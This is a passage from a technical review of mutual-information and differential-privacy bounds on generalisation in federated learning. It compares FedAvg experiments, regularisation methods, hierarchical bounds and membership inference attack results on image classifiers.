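Computing either version requires the model's loss on records and clients that it did not train on. Anyone who has those losses can measure the gap directly, so the loss-based bounds can help test the theory but cannot replace a test set.

### Tests with FedAvg

*Generalization in Federated Learning* tests the loss-based bounds on small image classifiers, with about 170,000 weights for MNIST and a million for CIFAR-10. In each of 300 rounds, every participating client trained for five passes over its data. To make the clients differ, the researchers sorted the images by label and gave each client two blocks, so most clients had only two classes. One set of experiments had 50 participating and 50 non-participating clients, with 10 to 250 images each. The other set varied the number of participating clients from 10 to 50.

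For each setting, the researchers drew three sets of candidates and client coins, and 15 sets of record coins for each, for a total of 720 complete runs of FedAvg. Both bounds stayed below 1 and came close to the measured gap. On MNIST, where the training error was small, the bound without the square root was much closer. On CIFAR-10, where the training error was not negligible, the square-root version was closer in most settings.

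The estimates for individual records use only 15 samples each, and estimates from so few samples tend to be too high. If a coin flip and a 0-or-1 loss are unrelated and errors are common, the estimated mutual information from 15 samples averages about 0.03 nats. The bound takes a square root, so it comes out at about 0.2 when it should be zero. The exact bounds are therefore probably tighter than the estimates.

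Sorting by label is a limited test of the client term. Yuan and colleagues found almost no participation gap when they divided handwritten digits among clients by label, but a clear one when each client was a single writer. They reason that a client with a few digits still sees the full variety of handwriting for those digits, so the participating clients together soon resemble the population. With very few clients, label sorting does leave a gap. If ten clients each hold two single-digit blocks, any one digit has roughly a one-in-nine chance of being absent from training, so on average about one of the ten digits is missing.

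Yuan and colleagues also propose a more realistic way to create artificial clients. They use a pretrained network to group similar images within each class, then match groups across classes to form clients with a consistent style. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this method produced a participation gap that dividing the data by label did not.

### Information as a training penalty

*Improving Generalization in Federated Learning with Model-Data Mutual Information Regularization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses mutual information to train the model as well as to analyse it. Each client minimises its training loss plus α·I(Ŵ;S(k)), where α sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is a probability distribution that gives higher probability to weights with a low training loss and to weights that were likely before the client saw its data. To sample from it, clients add random noise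 to every gradient step and pull their weights towards a running average of the global model. The server averages the results as usual.

The experiments used 100 clients, with 5% active in each round. On CIFAR-10 with strongly differing clients, the method reached 83.4% accuracy, against 79.3% for FedAvg. Some of this gain comes from the running average, since FedAvg with a similar average reached 82.1%. On Shakespeare text, the method reached 52.9%, FedAvg 46.1%, and FedAvg with the average 50.5%.

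As α increased, the training error rose slowly, while the test error first fell and then rose. The test errors for more and less similar clients moved closer together. The training error stayed below 1% and the test error above 16% throughout, so most of the generalisation gap remained even with the best penalty.

A client cannot compute I(Ŵ;S), the information the weights contain about all clients' data, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the sum of I(Ŵ;S(k)) over the clients and treat this sum as an upper bound. They assume that the clients' datasets are independent given the weights, which they list as a limitation. Under the more common assumption that the datasets are independent before training, the sum is a lower bound. For example, if the global model is the XOR of two clients' independent fair bits, each client's term is zero, but the model contains one bit of information about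 the two datasets together. The penalty can therefore miss information that appears only when the clients' data are combined.

They also prove a bound for a loss between 0 and 1, where D stands for the participating clients' data distributions:

generalisation error ≤ √( I(Ŵ;S)/(2nK) ) + √( I(Ŵ;D)/(2K) )

Zhang and colleagues cannot estimate I(Ŵ;D) because that would require data from clients that did not take part. But I(Ŵ;D) is at most I(Ŵ;S) by the data processing inequality, so reducing the information about the data also limits I(Ŵ;D).

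The record term in *Generalization in Federated Learning* is not always smaller than Zhang and colleagues', although the paper describes its bound as always tighter because supersample CMI never exceeds the corresponding mutual information. The term has a factor of 2 under the root where theirs has ½, so it is smaller only if the supersample CMI is less than a quarter of the mutual information. For models that reveal very little, the CMI is about half the mutual information, which makes the supersample term about 1.4 times as large. The supersample term is clearly smaller for exact, real-valued models, where I(Ŵ;S) is infinite.

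### Clusters, clients and records

Filatrella and colleagues extend the two levels to a tree of any depth. A population produces clusters, such as countries, each cluster produces clients, and each client produces records. Every node has a twin, and a coin flip decides which of the two is used. The generalisation error splits into one gap per level. Each gap is at most a constant times the average Wasserstein distance between the distribution of the trained model when the coin's result is known and its distribution when the result is unknown.

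This result implies the two-term bound above for losses between 0 and 1. It is also more precise about clients, because it conditions on the two candidate clients' distributions rather than their datasets. If those distributions are identical, the coin makes no difference and the client term is correctly zero.

Filatrella and colleagues compare the bound with the exact gap for a Gaussian mean, with the absolute distance |w − z| as the loss. For ten clients with ten records each and unit variance at both levels, their formulas give a true gap of 0.062 and a bound of 0.124, of which clients account for ten elevenths. The bound stays about twice the true gap as the amount of data grows, whereas the ratio for the square-root bound changes. The ratio grows with the depth of the tree, to about 2.4 when the clients also fall into clusters.

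The Lipschitz condition excludes error rates, unless one goes back to a distance that ignores how far the weights move. Applying the framework to a neural network would also require estimating the distance between distributions over millions of weights. The framework assumes that every node at a given level has the same number of children, and the general bound leaves out the communication between clients and server.

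### When clients' data differ

Researchers disagree on whether differences between clients raise or lower the generalisation error, partly because they measure different gaps. In the Gaussian example, keep the total variance of the population at 2 and move some of it from within clients to between them. For ten clients with ten records each:

| Variance within clients | Variance between clients | Out-of-sample gap | Participation gap | Loss on new clients |
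|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.040 | 0 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 2.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.004 | 0.36 | 2.18 |

As clients become more different from each other, the records within each client become more alike. A new record from a participating client is more like that client's training records, so the out-of-sample gap shrinks. But the participation gap grows by more, so the model does worse on new clients.

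Kavian, Chor and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity Matters even More in Distributed Learning*, find the same trend in the out-of-sample gap for one round of averaging. They bound the gap by the supersample CMI of the local models. For support vector machines, they show that a refined version of the bound falls as the distance between the clients' distributions grows. Their experiments on synthetic data and on MNIST, where the clients' images differed in noise or in the shape of the digits, agree with this.

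Sun, Niu and Wei had found that the generalisation error of FedAvg rises when clients' labels differ more. Kavian and colleagues attribute this to the number of rounds, which varied with the degree of difference in that experiment. Sefidgaran and colleagues had shown that more rounds increase the generalisation error. When Kavian and colleagues fixed the number of rounds, the generalisation error fell as clients' labels became more different. But their analysis covers only participating clients, so it does not show that a federation should prefer clients with different data.

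Recruiting more clients helps with both gaps. Yuan and colleagues kept the total number of handwritten digits fixed and varied how many writers supplied them, from 5% of the writers with 128 images each to 80% with eight each. Spreading the same amount of data over more writers improved accuracy both on new images from participating writers and on new writers. The same holds for new clients in the Gaussian example, where the loss exceeds the population variance by τ²/K + σ²/(nK). When nK is fixed, the second term is constant and the first falls as the number of clients, K, grows.

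## Whether privacy implies generalisation, and the reverse

The bounds on generalisation error use unconditional leakage, while differential privacy (DP) and its mutual-information version limit conditional leakage, so a proof that privacy implies generalisation has to connect the two. For a loss between 0 and 1, the argument has three steps:

1. The conditional leakage about every record is at most κ nats.
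2. The records are independent, so the unconditional leakage about each is also at most κ.
3. New records come from the same distribution as the training records, so the generalisation error is at most √(κ/2).

If training satisfies ε-DP for single records and ε is small, κ is about ε²/2 and the bound on the generalisation gap is about ε/2. With ε = 0.1, the expected error rates on training records and new records differ by at most 5 percentage points. Step 2 also holds under Yagli and colleagues' weaker definition, in which the attacker knows only the other records of the same client.

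### What fails without each premise

Without a limit on leakage, a model can be a lookup table of its training labels. If the labels are coin flips, the model makes no errors on the training records and mislabels about half of new ones.

If training entries are not independent, a model can have zero conditional leakage and still overfit. In Cuff and Yu's example, one coin flip sets all 1,000 entries, so their noisy mean has zero conditional leakage. But a model that predicts the rounded mean gets every training entry right and is right only half the time about a new entry with its own coin flip. This accuracy gap is 50 percentage points, whereas κ = 0 would imply no gap if the entries were independent.

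Federated data can have this structure when each client's records resemble one another. Suppose a federation has one client, whose records are all 0 or all 1. A model that fits these records will also be right about the client's new ones, so the out-of-sample gap is zero, but the participation gap is 50 points. Record-level DP does not limit the participation gap. Client-level DP does, because clients are drawn independently, so the three steps apply with a client's whole dataset in place of a record.

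The third step also requires that the loss has no extreme values. Suppose the "name-and-shame" algorithm publishes a record with probability 0.001, and the record has 1,000 equally likely values. The leakage is 0.007 nats. If the loss is 1,000 whenever the published value differs from the record being tested, and zero otherwise, the expected loss is zero on the training record and about 1 on a new one. With a maximum loss of 1, the gap between the two would be 0.001.

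### What differential privacy guarantees

Several papers use the differential privacy (DP) parameter ε to bound the generalisation error of a federated model. The bounds differ mainly in how much data DP must protect.

The corollary by Barnes and colleagues is at client level. It requires that no local model W(k) be more than e^ε times as probable under one dataset the client might hold as under any other. For Bregman losses and simple averaging, the generalisation error is then at most

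(1/K) · √( 2R² · min(ε, (e−1)ε²) / n )

For ten clients with 1,000 records each, R = ½ and ε = 0.1, this is 0.0003. The condition is very strict, because it limits each local model to about 0.005 nats of information on all 1,000 of its client's records together. If the clients satisfy DP only for single records, the per-record theorem in the same paper gives about ε/(2K), or 0.005, which still falls with the number of clients but no longer with the number of records per client.

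*Generalization in Federated Learning* covers new clients as well. For a global model with parameter ε′ and local models with parameter ε, both small, its result is

√( 2ε′(e^ε′ − 1)/K ) + √( 2ε(e^ε − 1)/n )

The paper defines DP for datasets that differ in one record, but its proof compares the real dataset with every other possible dataset. The bound therefore requires DP between any two datasets a client could hold, and its first term requires DP between any two collections of all the clients' data.

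With record-level DP, the bound can be false. Suppose the inputs come from an enormous set, and a coin flip has fixed the label of each. The model consists of one bit for every possible input. If the input is in the client's training data, its bit matches the label with probability 69%, and otherwise the bit is a fair coin. (If records disagree about a label, the majority counts, and a tie gives a fair coin.) Replacing one record changes the probability of any model by a factor of at most 2.6, which is less than e, so the algorithm satisfies DP with ε = 1. It misclassifies 31% of its training records and 50% of new ones. The gap is 19 percentage points however much data the client has, but for 1,000 records the second term of the formula allows only 4.5 points. (At ε = 1 the formula uses ε in place of ε(e^ε − 1), whichever is smaller.)

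When the variety of possible records is unlimited, no bound that relies on a fixed record-level ε can shrink to zero as the client collects more records. A larger dataset still helps indirectly, because an average over more records needs less noise for the same ε, so the client can choose a smaller ε.

Filatrella and colleagues assume DP at each step of a hierarchy. Each client's training hides one record, and each aggregator above it hides the model of one of its members. Their bound for a single round is

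2 · Σ √( min(ε, ε(e^ε − 1)) )

with one term per level, and it contains neither n nor K. For one level of clients and ε = 0.1 throughout, it comes to 0.41. Applying the three-step argument to each level gives about ε/2 per level, or 0.10 in total, so their bound is about four times too loose. That it does not shrink with more data is a consequence of the level at which they assume DP.

Liu, Shiu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality*, do get a bound that shrinks under record-level DP, for a single central dataset of N records. They assume that a record has only m possible values and that the order of the records does not matter. The model then depends on the data only through the count of each value. Because of DP, datasets with similar counts produce similar models, so a coarse grid of representative datasets is enough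 to describe the output. With t grid steps per count, the information about the whole dataset is at most

(m−1) · ( εN/t + ln t )

and Liu and colleagues refine this further. For 10,000 yes-or-no records and ε = 0.1, their tightest version gives 5.5 nats and a generalisation error of at most 0.017.

Most of this comes from the small number of values, not from privacy. The number of "yes" answers among 10,000 records has an entropy of at most 5.3 nats, so the generalisation gap of any model that depends only on this count is at most 0.016, even without DP. Their formulas improve on this only for smaller ε. The approach gives loose bounds when there are many possible values. For ten million records with a million possible values, such as search queries, and ε = 0.1, their bound on I(S;W) is about 2.4 million nats, which limits the gap only to 0.34. The three-step argument still gives 0.05.

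They also bound maximal leakage, a worst-case measure, and this bound limits the generalisation gap in individual training runs as well as on average. In the yes-or-no example, the probability that the gap exceeds 3 points is below one in 10,000.

For ten clients with 1,000 records each and ε = 0.1, the bounds compare as follows:

| Bound | What DP has to hide | Limit on the gap | Shrinks with more data |
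|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step argument | one record | 0.050 | no |
| Barnes and colleagues | a client's whole dataset | 0.0003 | yes |
| *Generalization in Federated Learning* | whole datasets, including all clients' data together | 0.050 | yes |
| Filatrella and colleagues | one record, and one client's model | 0.41 | no |
| Liu and colleagues (pooled yes-or-no records) | one record | 0.017 | yes |

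Only the results in the third and fourth rows include the participation gap, so the limits are not all for the same quantity.

### What a gap proves about leakage

The three-step argument also works in reverse. If the gap is g for a loss between 0 and 1, the average unconditional leakage per record must be at least

2g²

If the error rate is 20 percentage points higher on new records than on training records, the weights leak at least 0.08 nats per record on average. For 10,000 independent records, the weights carry at least 800 nats about the dataset. The CIFAR-100 model that Yuan and colleagues trained had a gap of 42.6 points, which means a leak of at least 0.36 nats per record.

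Secure aggregation cannot prevent this leakage, because it is in the global model that every client receives. An attacker can exploit it without the weights, by guessing "training record" when the model classifies a record correctly and "new record" otherwise. If the two kinds of record are equally likely, the guess is right with probability ½ + g/2, where g is training accuracy minus test accuracy. For a gap of 20 points, that is 60%.

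But a generalisation gap is weak evidence against a claim of DP. A 20-point gap rules out record-level ε-DP only for ε below about 0.4, and even the CIFAR-100 gap rules it out only below about 0.9. Many systems use larger values of ε, so their models can overfit heavily without violating the guarantee.

### Good generalisation without privacy

A model that generalises well is not necessarily private. In the Gaussian example, the mean of 100 records has a generalisation error of only 0.020, but its conditional leakage is infinite.

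The unconditional leakage can be large too. Suppose each record has 1,000 independent coordinates. According to the formulas that Barnes and colleagues use, the gap, the leakage and the loss all grow in proportion to the number of coordinates. The gap therefore stays at about 2% of the loss, while the leakage rises from 0.005 to 5 nats per record. An attacker who knows the population mean can pick the real training record from two candidates about 99% of the time by choosing the one that points more in the direction of the published mean.

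A model can also leak a record without using it for prediction. Suppose a client's software copies one patient's record into an unused parameter. The losses on training and new records do not change, so neither does the generalisation error, but anyone who receives the weights can read the record. Someone who can only query the model learns nothing from that parameter. The loss-based bounds on generalisation error do not depend on it either, so a small bound is no evidence that the weights are safe to share.

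### Attacks on a thousand models

Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, measured how closely attack success follows the generalisation gap. They trained more than 1,000 ResNet-18 image classifiers on the same CIFAR images with different training methods, using central rather than federated training. They attacked each model with LiRA, which trains many comparison models to learn how the loss on a record changes when that record is in the training data. They measured success as the share of training records the attack identifies while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other records. Random guessing would identify 0.1%.

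Attack success rose clearly with the generalisation gap, but it differed by up to a factor of 10 between models with the same gap. The gap was still a better predictor than test accuracy, because success differed by up to a factor of 100 between models with the same test accuracy. Among models with the same gap, the more accurate ones tended to be more vulnerable.

Their smaller experiments include two models with similar generalisation gaps but an even larger difference in attack success. One model, whose training they stopped early, had 86% accuracy on training images and 68.3% on new ones, a gap of 17.7 points. The attack identified 0.16% of its training images, barely more than chance. The other, trained to completion on images with random patches removed and random mirroring, had a gap of 17.5 points, and the attack identified 4.61%. Both gaps imply an average leakage of at least 0.06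 nats per record. The likely reason for the difference is that an attacker can confidently identify more records when leakage is concentrated in a few of them than when the same amount is spread thinly over all.

Carlini and colleagues, who developed the membership-inference attack LiRA, found in 2022 that models with similar generalisation gaps could differ a hundredfold in vulnerability, and that more accurate models were more vulnerable. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that those models were trained on different images, some much easier to attack than others.

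They recommend combining several kinds of data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images. Using all of their techniques raised test accuracy from 76.6% to 89.2% and cut attack success from 19.56% to 0.18%. But part of that reduction may be due to a weakness in the attack. It did worse when its comparison models used the same augmentation as the target, even though an attacker can always ignore extra knowledge about the training. A stronger attack might therefore succeed more often.

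### A small gap is not a small error

A classifier that ignores its training data and always gives the same answer leaks nothing, and its expected generalisation error, the gap between its error on training data and on new data, is zero. On a balanced yes-or-no task it is still wrong half the time. Privacy therefore guarantees that the training error is a reliable estimate of the error on new data, but not that either is low.

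*Generalization in Federated Learning* gives a condition under which a small generalisation gap implies a good model. If the global model has the lowest possible average training loss, its expected loss on new clients exceeds that of the best possible model by at most the gap. This holds because the best possible model cannot have a lower training loss than the global model, and the best model's expected training loss equals its expected loss on new clients. The noise added for DP usually keeps training from reaching the lowest training loss, so a smaller gap may come with a higher training loss.

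Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that some data make this tradeoff unavoidable, because they contain many rare cases. Suppose that half of all records are easy and any model classifies them correctly. The other half are spread evenly over 1,000 rare types, and the label of each type is a coin flip that nothing else predicts. In a training set of 1,000 records, about 300 of the rare types appear exactly once. Compare a model that memorises the labels of these single examples with one that guesses them:

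| | Training error | Error on new records | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises single examples | 0% | 15% | 15 points |
| Guesses their labels | 15% | 23% | 8 points |

The model that memorises has twice the generalisation gap but is clearly the better model. If the rare types are rare diseases, the patients whose records it memorises are also the easiest for an attacker to recognise.

### Whether accurate models have to leak

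Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove that leakage is unavoidable in a different setting, stochastic convex optimisation, where a learner looks for weights that minimise an average loss and the loss is convex in the weights. They assume that the weights have limited length and the loss is Lipschitz. A learner has accuracy α if, for every data distribution, its expected loss is with high probability within α of the best possible.

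A number of records proportional to 1/α² is enough to reach accuracy α, however many weights the model has. Attias and colleagues construct problems where, for every learner with accuracy α, some data distribution makes the supersample CMI at least a constant times 1/α². On that distribution, a learner that uses as few records as possible must therefore reveal the membership of a constant fraction of them. For strongly convex losses, the number of records and the lower bound on CMI are both of order 1/α instead.

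They also describe an attacker who identifies that fraction of the training records with high confidence and rarely accuses a new record. Their method builds on fingerprinting, a technique from earlier attacks on published averages. Under ε-DP, an attacker can accuse training records at most e^ε times as often as new ones. A learner with a small ε therefore needs more than about 1/α² records to reach accuracy α on these problems, and the number of records must grow with the number of weights.

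This is a worst-case result. For each learner there is some distribution on which it leaks, but it may leak much less on ordinary data. The theorem also does not apply directly to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their weights.

The same problems show that information bounds cannot always explain why a model generalises. Livni proved in 2023 that in convex problems of this kind, for some data distribution, the mutual information I(S;W) between an accurate learner's training data and its weights must grow with the number of weights, even though the number of records needed does not. Bounds based on I(S;W) are therefore useless for large models in these problems. But Attias and colleagues point out that this result does not show that the learner memorises many records, since a single high-dimensional record can hold that much information.

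Supersample CMI avoids this ambiguity because each record adds at most one bit. In 2023, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues showed that it still fails to explain the performance of gradient descent on some convex problems. Attias and colleagues extended this result to every learner that needs an amount of data independent of the number of weights. When CMI is proportional to the number of training records n, the bound √(2·CMI/n) stays constant as n grows, while the true error goes to zero. The version of the bound with one term per record fails in the same way.

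In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) reply that the failure comes from measuring the information in the exact weights. The counterexamples need the number of weights to grow very fast with the number of records n, for example faster than n⁴. Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore project the weights onto a random space with far fewer dimensions, round the result, and map it back to the original space. The original model's generalisation error is at most a CMI bound for the compressed model plus the average difference between the two models' generalisation errors. On the problems of Livni and of Attias and colleagues, the new bound falls in proportion to 1/√n.

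For models with a non-convex loss that depends on a linear function of the weights, they obtain the slower rate 1/n^¼. Other work also addresses Haghifam and colleagues' counterexample. A mutual-information bound that allows for compression falls as 1/n on that example, and Wang and Mao resolved it with a measure of how much the model changes when one training record changes.

Sefidgaran and colleagues also prove that any learning algorithm has a substitute that does not memorise its training data, whatever the distribution, and has a comparable generalisation error. They conclude that good generalisation does not require memorisation. This does not contradict the theorem of Attias and colleagues, because that theorem is about accuracy and the substitute only has to match the gap between training and test performance. If both results hold for the same problem, a substitute that does not memorise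 cannot also be as accurate on every distribution with as few records.

A compressed substitute for the weights also gives no privacy if it is used only in the proof. Clients in a federated round still send their original weights, which leak just as much even if a compressed version would explain why the model generalises. To protect their records, clients would have to send the compressed weights instead and accept any loss of accuracy from the compression.
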